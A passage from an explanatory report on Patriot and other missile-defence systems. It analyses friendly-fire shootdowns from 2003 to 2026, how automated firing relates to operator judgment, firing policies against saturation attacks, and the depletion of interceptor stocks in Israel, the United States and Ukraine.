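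A passage of the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits Hawley's version better. According to the passage, the control post ordered the battery "to launch status", and two interceptors were then launched. Such an order could have had the effect Hawley describes.

The two accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. CENTCOM concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile, and Hawley described the case the same way in 2007. Ten years later he wrote that the missile track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars or from some other source. The PAC-3 interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead of a missile at the predicted place.

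CENTCOM did not explain how two batteries could have mistaken a cruising fighter for a short-range ballistic missile, which flies several times as fast. The later explanation accounts for the mistake, because a track created by interference could show almost any speed.

Some evidence suggests that false tracks were also appearing elsewhere. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, was with the battery that the F-16 attacked. A report quoted in the AI Incident Database describes operators there seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, later asked whether chronic faults in Patriot had contributed to White's death. This evidence makes Hawley's explanation plausible, though it does not prove what was on the screens on 2 April.

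The second battery's report was reassuring only if its errors were independent of the first's. If each battery misreads one friendly jet in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both will misread the same jet only once in a million. But if the same interference or faulty rule causes the errors in both, they could both mistake a friendly jet for a missile nearly once in 1,000.

The Tornado battery had too little information from other units, so a common air picture like the one IBCS is meant to provide might have saved the Tornado. It would not necessarily have saved White in the F/A-18, because the command posts in that case shared wrong information, and a false track in a shared picture reaches every post.

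An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought that was unfair, since it relied on hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. CENTCOM announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How rare errors became 18 percent of engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

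Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But by Hawley's count Patriot fired at only 11 targets, so those two aircraft made up 18 percent of its engagements.

Both figures are correct. The first divides the errors by the number of friendly flights, and the second by the number of times Patriot fired. The second is much higher because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

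The share of false alarms can be calculated for other error rates. Let N be the number of friendly sorties, f the share that the system mistakes for missiles, and M the number of real missiles, all of which set off an alarm. Then

share of alarms that are false = f × N/(f × N + M)

If the system misreads 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 sorties produce about 4 false alarms. The nine real missiles bring the total to about 13 alarms. The next table compares the nine missiles of 2003 with a hypothetical attack of 900 missiles among the same number of friendly flights.

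| Friendly sorties misread | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false, 9 missiles | Share of alarms that are false, 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 shootdowns) | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

For 99 percent of its alarms to be real, the system could misread no more than about 1 sortie in 450,000 if it faced 9 missiles, or about 1 in 4,500 if it faced 900. The same software can therefore be acceptable in a heavy missile attack and dangerous on an ordinary day of an air campaign. It would shoot down the same number of aircraft by mistake in both cases, but firing at every alarm would do far more good in the heavy attack.

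If 1 sortie in 10,000 is misread, an alarm has a 69 percent chance of being real. That is above the 50 percent firing threshold calculated earlier for when losing a friendly aircraft counts as much as the damage prevented, but below the 80 percent threshold for when it counts four times as much.

An average over all alarms can hide differences between types of target. Patriot fired at ten apparent ballistic missiles, and nine of them were real. The only time it fired at an apparent anti-radiation missile, it hit the Tornado. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but it supports the British board's view that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been stricter. Stricter criteria for that class would not have slowed Patriot's response to ballistic missiles.

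The same reasoning applies to a missing IFF reply. If transponders had failed to answer on 1 percent of friendly sorties in this war, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, or about 46 for every enemy missile. A missing reply alone would then have been poor evidence that an object was hostile, so the crew would also have needed good evidence from its speed, height and path.

The figure of 1 in 20,000 rests on only two events, so the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 170,000 and 1 in 6,000. Many of the 41,000 sorties must have stayed outside Patriot's radar coverage, so the rate among aircraft it tracked was higher. The figure also leaves out misclassifications that did not lead to a launch.

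Several batteries could track the same aircraft. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries, so the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a tiny chance of error in each one makes a few shootdowns likely.

### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had revealed this many times, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. The United States and its allies have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, a newer encrypted signal.

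The second was poor sharing of data among Patriot, Navy ships and airborne radar aircraft. The links and software needed to exchange and match tracks did not exist, although people tended to assume that these systems did so routinely. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection even to its own battalion.

The third was that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but considered it a poor match for this war. It wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also expected future wars to be harder, because Patriot might have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would then have to check more objects while more missiles were arriving.

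The panel partly pinned its hopes on MEADS, a planned successor to Patriot with radars that could cover all directions and better links to other systems. The US Army later dropped MEADS and now pursues part of the same aim with IBCS.

Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 studying how such errors had become likely. They read inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train. They found that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified objects. Software updates had not fully solved the problem, and crews had not been warned about it in training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether they could.

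The laboratory mainly recommended that the Army redesign the division of work between computer and crew so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it train more capable crews. The Army's own board of inquiry had called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Defense Science Board wanted simulator exercises to include confusing situations and surprises.

The Royal Air Force also changed its procedures. The officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. A check in the air could catch a fault that appeared after the ground test, but the crew would still depend on the cockpit warning to detect one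 that developed later in the mission.

### What changed in Patriot, and what did not

The Army developed a software update, PDB-6, to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. The Army also added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post, where a larger team could follow the air battle and decide when to fire. The idea came from the combat information centres of Navy cruisers. By creating the center, the Army implicitly accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone.

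The centre had to improve the crews' understanding of the situation without using up the time they had to decide. If the figure of under 10 seconds for the Tornado is right, even a short discussion could take too long.

The Army then tested the changes with a unit that had trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. During the training, Hawley's team had warned that crews were completing the scheduled events without reaching the required skill level. In the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks, matched them wrongly and lost network connections.

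An Army evaluation concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the current standard provided. According to Hawley, those who asked to release the software to units mostly ignored this problem. The results did not prove that the new software was worse than the old, because a poorly prepared crew can make either look bad, but the Army would have to use the new software with the crews it had.

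By 2017 the Army had made more progress. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted Patriot could be wrong. Firing decisions received more oversight, and trainees practised cases like those of 2003. Instructors encouraged them to question the computer's classifications and taught them how.

Other problems persisted. The training courses were not much longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at running an air battle. Tests of later Patriot software continued to produce the same kinds of errors, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

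Patriot's record after the 2003 war is not enough to determine how much the reforms helped. The Air Force had taken away the batteries' authority to fire independently, and Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. The absence of further shootdowns is therefore partly because Patriot was not firing. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and misclassified before and after the changes.

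### Was automation involved in later cases?

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also nearly hit a second jet.

According to Janes, Navy investigators blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members speak up firmly when they think a colleague is making a mistake. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also lists rushed training and failed equipment as causes.

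The Gettysburg has the Aegis air defence system, which can fire automatically, but none of these findings describes an automatic launch. The case resembles the Tornado's in that poor training and equipment left people with a false picture of the airspace. It also weakens the hope that a larger control room will prevent such errors, because the Army had modelled its Fire Coordination Center on the combat information centre of this kind of cruiser. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* discusses the strain that long Red Sea deployments put on the crews of these centres.

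Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot in August 2024 during a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a Ukrainian member of parliament, blamed a Patriot crew. Her allegation alone does not establish that a Patriot hit the jet or that the battery was in automatic mode, so the case is weak evidence about automation.

The largest recent loss came in the war with Iran, on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation.

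Many people suspected Kuwait's Patriots. Three days after the incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described this as the general consensus and used the case to warn about AI in weapons. But it also acknowledged that the cause might be human error, and that The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

Those sources, three people familiar with the initial reports, told the Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) repeats the claim that the F/A-18's pilot launched the missiles by accident. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ could not confirm the report but considered it consistent with the damage visible on one of the downed jets.

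The Kuwaiti fighter also appears to have been close enough for its pilot to see the American jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* called an error at that distance "bizarre" and said it was far from clear how it could have happened. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* still mentions both the fighter and ground-based missiles as possible causes.

No findings from the official investigation appear to have become public by early December 2026. The evidence so far suggests that the Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, the case is not an example of automatic engagement by Patriot, though it shows that a human pilot can misidentify several friendly aircraft in a row.

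The F-16 pilot who attacked the Patriot battery in 2003 made a similar mistake, so people would still shoot at their own side if every air defence system required human approval. The known cases do not show whether people make this mistake more or less often than automatic systems, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft either has correctly left alone.

The United States lost another jet on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The pilot was rescued in good condition. Iran had previously launched several drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces in the area. It is unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16, and CENTCOM has not indicated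 that automation played a part.

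## What happens when there are more missiles than the defence can handle?

In a saturation attack, some missiles get through because the defence runs out of capacity to track threats and guide interceptors, out of time, or out of interceptors. An extra radar adds to tracking and guidance capacity, earlier warning gives the defence more time, and a delivery of interceptors adds to its stock. The damage on the ground looks the same in all three cases, so outsiders often cannot tell what the defence ran out of.

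### Capacity, time and stock

A radar divides its time among the objects it follows, so every extra track leaves less time for the others. Guiding interceptors in flight takes capacity too. Let G be the number of interceptors that a group of batteries can guide at once, and f the number of seconds for which each needs guidance. W is the time between the first possible launch and the last possible interception, and S is the number of interceptors in the launchers. The batteries can then fire at most

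min(S, G × W/f)

interceptors, meaning the smaller of the two numbers. Armies keep most such capacities secret, so the figures here are invented. With 100 interceptors in the launchers, guidance for 24 at once, 25-second flights and 50 seconds in which to fight, the limit is 48. The other 52 never leave the launchers. If 80 missiles attack and each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, about 10 of the 48 missiles engaged get through, and so do all of the remaining 32. More interceptors would not change this result, but a second group of batteries with its own radars could.

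Time limits people as well as machines. In the earlier example, an operator with 30 seconds could decide on only 6 of 60 threats.

During a barrage, the defence can usually fire only the interceptors already in its launchers, because reloading takes longer than the barrage lasts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* notes that a THAAD battery with six launchers holds 48 interceptors. American crews reportedly fired more than 150 in the 12 days of the June 2025 war, or over three full loads for a battery of that size. In a longer war, the defence also depends on the interceptors in its depots, and eventually on how fast factories can make more.

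### One attack, three ways to fire

Suppose 80 missiles are approaching and the defence has 100 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8. Suppose also, for now, that guidance capacity is not a limit and that the interceptors fail independently. The table compares the average results of three firing policies.

| Policy | Interceptors fired | Missiles stopped | Leakers | Interceptors per missile stopped |
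|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at each of the first 50 missiles | 100 | 48 | 32 | 2.1 |
| One at each missile, and a second at 20 of them | 100 | 67 | 13 | 1.5 |
| One at each missile, then one at each survivor | 96 | 77 | 3 | 1.25 |

Under the first policy, the defence fires two interceptors at each of the first 50 missiles and none at the other 30. Both interceptors miss 4 percent of the time, so 2 of the 50 missiles get through, along with the other 30. Under the second, the defence fires one interceptor at each of 60 missiles, of which 12 get through, and two at each of the other 20, of which about one gets through.

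Under the third policy, shoot-look-shoot, the defence fires one interceptor at each missile, then one more at each survivor. The first 80 interceptors leave 16 survivors on average, and 16 more reduce these to about 3. Firing two at every missile from the start would give the same result but use 160 interceptors instead of 96, so knowing which missiles survived saves 64.

The defence needs time to find out whether its first shot hit before firing a second. Under the assumptions used earlier for a ballistic missile, a second shot takes at least 35 seconds. Faster software saves interceptors only if it frees enough time for that second shot. It changes little if the crew already has two minutes to spare, or if the crew is 20 seconds short and the software saves 3.

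The defence will often have time for a second shot at some missiles but not at others. Suppose the radars detect half of the 80 missiles early and half late. After one shot at each, the defence has 20 interceptors left. It can keep 8 for the expected survivors of the early group and immediately fire the other 12 at missiles in the late group. About 8 missiles then get through, compared with 13 if it had fired all 20 without waiting for results. Software is well suited to this calculation because the right split changes with every new track.

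The 20 spare interceptors are enough on average, but in about one attack in ten, more than 20 missiles survive the first round and the defence cannot fire at all of them again. The radar may also mistake destroyed missiles for survivors. If it does this with one in ten, the crew wastes about 6 interceptors on debris, and the 20 spares are no longer enough on average.

### When every interceptor misses for the same reason

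A second shot helps much less when both shots could fail for the same reason, such as a bad track, a wrong setting or a software error that affects every interceptor fired at the target.

In the earlier example, one missile in ten had a track too poor for any interceptor to hit it, yet a single shot still had a kill probability of about 0.8. A test programme that fired one interceptor at each target would therefore not reveal the problem. But shoot-look-shoot would leave about 9 leakers out of 80 instead of 3. Eight of the 9 are the missiles with bad tracks, and a third or fourth shot based on the same track would miss them too.

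A fault can also affect a whole attack. Suppose that in one attack out of ten, a software error makes every interceptor miss, and that in the other nine, each interceptor hits 89 percent of the time. The average is again about 9 leakers per attack, but about one missile gets through in a normal attack and all 80 in a bad one. A defence that has performed well in eight or nine attacks may still have such a fault.

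Detection failures are the clearest real examples of a single fault affecting every battery that relies on the same warning. In June 2025, an Iranian missile hit a public square in Haifa and lightly injured three people. The Israeli military first suspected a failed interceptor, but then found that a technical failure had kept the missile from being detected correctly, which a larger stock of interceptors would not have prevented. No sirens sounded and no battery fired, according to a Times of Israel report archived by Airwars.

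In March 2026, two Hezbollah missiles struck a satellite station and the city of Ramle. Attempts to shoot them down failed, and again no sirens sounded in the areas they hit, Fabian reports. The military called this an "isolated failure", said it had intercepted similar weapons before, and made adjustments after an investigation. Different organisations handle interception and warning, so a fault in the tracking data they share could plausibly explain why both failed, though the military did not say this was the cause.

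### Iran's attack of October 2024

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* reconstructs the defence from a video by a Jordanian photographer, statements by the US Navy, and impact data collected by the researchers Steve Fetter and David Wright. About 20 missiles failed soon after launch. Israel and the US Navy fired some 30 interceptors at the other 180 while they were in space, and 165 missiles came down towards their targets.

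The 30 interceptors therefore stopped at most 15 missiles. If the defenders fired one at each target, at least half of the interceptors missed. If they fired two, they may have stopped every missile they aimed at. Arms Control Wonk considers two per target more likely but calls this a guess. Either way, the upper layer stopped less than a tenth of the attack, leaving the rest to the lower layers.

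Those layers stopped about 80 percent of the missiles around Tel Aviv, but only about 65 percent at Nevatim, a southern air base targeted by roughly half the missiles. The difference looks like the result of saturation. Arms Control Wonk suggests that the attack may have overwhelmed Nevatim's battle manager and emptied its launchers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that Iran coordinated its launches closely enough to prevent Israeli crews from reloading.

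Another possible explanation is that Israel defended the base less vigorously, since a missile that lands on an airfield usually does less harm than one that lands in a city. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), a report for JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close defence ties between the United States and Israel, supports this view. It describes how Israel evacuated several bases, used its Arrow interceptors to protect key equipment such as radars, and let some missiles land elsewhere. If this was deliberate, it was a good choice, because, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the 32 missiles that got through at Nevatim damaged no aircraft.

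The two explanations can both be true, because a commander who expects to run out of interceptors has a strong reason to leave an airfield partly undefended. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the battle manager was overloaded, interceptors were short, or someone decided to hold fire.

The number of impacts is disputed. The open-source count is about 45, while officials told JINSA that about 100 missiles struck Israeli bases. The share of the 180 missiles that failed to arrive is therefore three quarters by the first count and at most 44 percent by the second. Cameras may have missed impacts inside closed bases, but the officials gave no list of impact sites that others could check.

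### The war of June 2025

Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days in June 2025, by Cicurel's count. Israeli officials told JINSA that 532 of them threatened Israeli territory. Israel and the United States tried to intercept 322 and stopped 273, or 85 percent. The other 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure.

So the defenders left about 210 missiles alone, probably because these were failing in flight or heading for open ground. Firing two interceptors at each of the 532 missiles would have taken 1,064 interceptors, compared with 644 for the other 322. Choosing targets well can therefore save hundreds of interceptors, even against ballistic missiles.

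The number of interceptors the defenders fired is less clear. US forces reportedly used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 of the Navy's SM-3s. Cicurel estimates that these made up about 70 percent of the total, which implies a total of only about 330, hardly more than one for each missile engaged. Defenders typically fire at least two per missile, according to the Hindustan Times. Perhaps the crews often waited to see whether the first interceptor hit before firing another, but it seems more likely that the estimate leaves out many Israeli interceptors, for which Israel has published no figures.

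During the war, the Arrow system's allocation software combined data from American and Israeli units and recommended to people which units should fire, at what and in what order, Cicurel writes. Crews could use shoot-look-shoot or fire two interceptors before looking, depending on the threat. American units almost never fired without Israel's knowledge, which must have reduced how often both countries engaged the same missile by accident. Cicurel does not describe how the software ranked the options.

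Larger barrages were not always more successful. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers the smaller, less organised attacks of June 2025 easier to handle than the one in October 2024. But Cicurel finds that during the June war, the smaller, more frequent waves after 18 June had higher hit rates than the large early ones. Overloaded radars or computers are an unlikely explanation, since the later waves contained fewer missiles. Iran had switched to heavier, more accurate missiles and aimed more of them at cities, where Israel had to try to intercept them. Falling Israeli interceptor stocks may also have contributed.

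### The failures at Dimona and Arad

Iran fired 650 missiles at Israel over 40 days in the 2026 war, according to a tally linked in *Israel’s Arrow 4 Next-Generation Missile Defense Interceptor Has Been Tested* (Newdick, 2026). On 22 March, an Israeli military spokesman said that Iran had fired more than 400 so far and that the defence had intercepted about 92 percent (IntelliNews, *Israeli air defence faces criticism over decision-making*, 2026). That percentage probably covers only the missiles Israel tried to stop, since about two fifths of the missiles in June 2025 needed no interceptor.

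David's Sling had failed twice the evening before, at Dimona and Arad, about three hours apart. The military called the failures unrelated but confirmed to AFP that the system had malfunctioned (via Arab News). The air force denied a systemic fault and said David's Sling had intercepted missiles of the same family before, Calcalist reports.

Chance could easily produce two failures in one evening, even without a shared fault. If Israel engaged the same share of missiles as in June 2025, it had fired at about 240 by then and missed about 19. If those misses were spread at random over the 23 days, about one day in five would have two or more. This is only a rough check, because Israel does not publish separate results for David's Sling. The Jerusalem Post notes that this was one of several major failures of the system in the war.

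The military chose to use David's Sling against both missiles. Kershner writes in *Israel's missile defence system under scrutiny after Iranian attack* that, according to Israeli media, the military did not fire Arrow 3 at either one. Concern about Arrow stocks dated from the previous year's war. Kochav, the former air defence commander, told Kershner that Israel was trying to stretch the abilities of its lower layers, and that this sometimes works.

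Arrow 3 intercepts missiles in space, before David's Sling can engage them, so a commander must decide whether to save Arrow 3 interceptors without knowing whether David's Sling will succeed. Suppose Arrow 3 has a 0.9 probability of destroying a given missile and David's Sling has a 0.7 probability. If only David's Sling fires at 100 missiles, 30 get through. If Arrow 3 fires first and David's Sling engages the survivors, only 3 get through, but Israel uses 100 Arrow 3 interceptors. A commander who expects a long war may reasonably let more missiles through now to keep a stronger defence for later. If the military made that choice, families in Dimona and Arad suffered the consequences.

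### How far American stocks have fallen

The United States entered 2026 with roughly 2,300 Patriot interceptors, according to a CSIS estimate reported in CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that by late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS put the remainder at between 759 and 827, about a third, and that THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278.

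*The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites internal Pentagon estimates from April that more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors had already been used. Subtracting these from 2,300 leaves about 1,100 in April, which is consistent with a figure of about 800 after the July fighting. Some later articles still use CSIS's older numbers. For example, The Maritime Executive's *War With Iran Has Left Western World Exposed to Ballistic Missiles* calculates that only 70 THAAD interceptors might remain, starting from 360 instead of 452. The Pentagon maintains that it has a deep arsenal.

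Refilling the stock will take years. The United States received only 172 Patriot interceptors in its 2026 budget year, and CSIS expects stocks to return to their pre-war level no earlier than 2029, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Lockheed Martin delivered more than 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors to all its customers in 2025 and aims for 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. The war only partly explains the shortage. Two months before it began, General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, warned that stocks of Patriot and THAAD would stay dangerously low until 2030.

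A small stock of interceptors affects political decisions. In July 2026, President Trump put off a major escalation against Iran partly because of concern about interceptors, according to a New York Times report that Crissy cites. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that outsiders cannot know whether that concern was decisive. A week earlier, a ballistic missile had got through during a combined missile and drone attack and killed American soldiers in Jordan.

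Park expects in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the shortage may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. One such risk would be firing one interceptor at a missile where crews used to fire two. If each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8 and there is no time to check the result and fire again, 20 percent of the missiles would get through instead of 4 percent.

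### Ukraine runs short of Patriot interceptors

Ukraine depends on Patriot more than any other country under attack. Its air force spokesman calls Patriot the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missile, according to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Ukraine also has two French-Italian SAMP/T batteries with some ability to intercept ballistic missiles, but they are short of interceptors too.

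| Period in 2026 | Ballistic missiles fired | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| March | Not given | About 70% |
| July | Not given | 20% |
| 1 August | 27 | 4% (one missile) |
| Night of 5 August | Not given | 0% |
| September to November | About 331, including hypersonic missiles | 8% (26 missiles) |

The figures for March, July and 5 August come from the Hindustan Times, and the one for 1 August from its *Ukraine out of stock, allies in a queue*. The last row is from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine's air force publishes how many missiles it stops but no longer how many Russia fires, so the total of 331 is a research group's estimate. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, but only a huge error would bring it near the 70 percent of March.

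The fall closely followed the supply of interceptors. A Ukrainian official said the country had 10 Patriot missiles left on 7 October and "only a few" after the next attacks (Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph*). Ukraine's defence against drones did not collapse in the same way. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped about 83 percent of more than 1,900 drones, including 77 percent of the faster jet-powered ones (UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones in one week*). This suggests that Ukraine could still detect attacks and direct a defence, but it is indirect evidence about Patriot because Ukraine stops most drones by other means, such as mobile gun teams and jamming.

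Russia has also changed its attacks to combine ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, drones and decoys, so crews have more to sort through, and a Patriot battery may be in the wrong place. These problems probably lowered the interception rate too, but even a crew that sorts the threats well can't stop them without interceptors.

### What does fast automation add to the risk?

Fast software can use up interceptors before anyone has considered whether more missiles will follow. If its threshold for firing is too low, or if it always fires two interceptors at each missile, it can empty the launchers in the first minute. Whether this happened in 2025 or 2026 is unknown, because the published estimates give the number of interceptors used but not who or what decided to fire them. A human policy of firing two at each missile would explain the high use just as well.

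Asking people to approve every shot could waste even more. Suppose ten operators share the 80 missiles of the example and take 5 seconds per missile. They would approve the last shots after 40 seconds, which is longer than the 35 seconds a second shot takes. If the delay rules out shoot-look-shoot altogether, the number of leakers rises from about 3 to 13. Commanders can prevent most of these extra leakers by setting firing limits beforehand, which the software then applies at full speed.

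A single error, such as a false track in a shared air picture, can also spread across many batteries. Early results can reveal such an error. With a kill probability of 0.8, five interceptors in a row all miss only about once in 3,000 tries, so five straight misses at the start of an attack strongly suggest that something is wrong. But if the software launches 80 interceptors within a few seconds, all of them are in the air before the first result could prompt the defence to switch to another radar or another type of interceptor.

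Pausing also has a drawback. If the rule is to stop after any three misses in a row, bad luck alone will trigger it in about 40 percent of attacks with 80 shots, compared with about 2 percent if the rule requires five. The software can apply the rule faster than a person could, and alert the crew. Checks by separate crews would help only if the crews had separate information, which the two batteries that misidentified the same F/A-18 in 2003 apparently lacked.

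Software can also rely on patterns that the attacker has since changed. Joanna van der Merwe argued in a 2021 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Iron Dome works within fixed parameters and that Israel could not update them fast enough during intense fighting. Manara Magazine makes a similar argument about Iran's less predictable attacks in 2026. Neither source documents a case in which outdated software let a missile through. The part of the software that predicts ballistic paths is also fairly safe from this problem, because gravity affects a missile the same way whatever tactics the attacker uses.

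Forecasts of what the enemy will do next are more vulnerable. If the defence with 100 interceptors faces two barrages of 80 missiles, with no resupply in between, it can stop about 80 of the 160 missiles, whether it spends nearly everything on the first barrage or saves half for the second. If all the missiles are equally dangerous, a wrong forecast does no harm. But if the first barrage is aimed at bases and the second at cities, the defence should have saved most of its interceptors for the second. Cicurel describes a shift of this kind in June 2025, when Iran began with military targets and soon turned to infrastructure and cities.

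Slower human control does very little harm here, because a commander can reconsider the size of the reserve between barrages, when there are hours to think, talk to intelligence officers and look at what the last attack hit. Commanders can misread the enemy too, but they can take account of an event that appears in no past data.

### Where would better allocation help, and where would only more interceptors?

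Better allocation helps most when one place is overloaded while nearby batteries have interceptors and guidance capacity to spare. If that was the situation at Nevatim in October 2024, a network that let other batteries take some of the missiles could have raised the 65 percent. It would not have helped if those batteries were out of range or needed their interceptors to protect Tel Aviv.

Firing a second interceptor only if the first misses, known as shoot-look-shoot, can also stretch a limited stock. If the United States has about 800 Patriot interceptors and fires two at every missile, it can engage 400 missiles. With shoot-look-shoot it needs an average of 1.2 per missile, so it can engage about 670. Either way, 4 percent of the missiles get through. To engage 670 by firing two at each, it would need some 530 more interceptors, or about three years of deliveries at the 2026 rate. The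 real gain would be smaller, because crews often lack time for a second shot and the interceptors are spread around the world.

Ukraine shows the limits of allocation. The estimate of 331 missiles in 83 days is about 120 a month, while the United States delivered an average of 12 Patriot interceptors a month in 2026. Even if every interceptor hit, they would stop only 10 percent of the missiles. With a kill probability of 0.8, they would stop 8 percent, which happens to match Ukraine's interception rate in the autumn. Software could help Ukraine decide which power station to protect with its last interceptors, but no allocation could have restored March's interception rate of 70 percent.

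President Zelensky has asked for about 150 interceptors a month, or 1.25 for each missile. That is just enough for shoot-look-shoot if every battery is in the right place and has time for a second shot. Firing two at each missile would take 240 a month. On 30 October the United States approved a possible sale of 500 PAC-3 MSE interceptors to Ukraine, which would last a little over three months at the requested rate, but deliveries may not start for several years.
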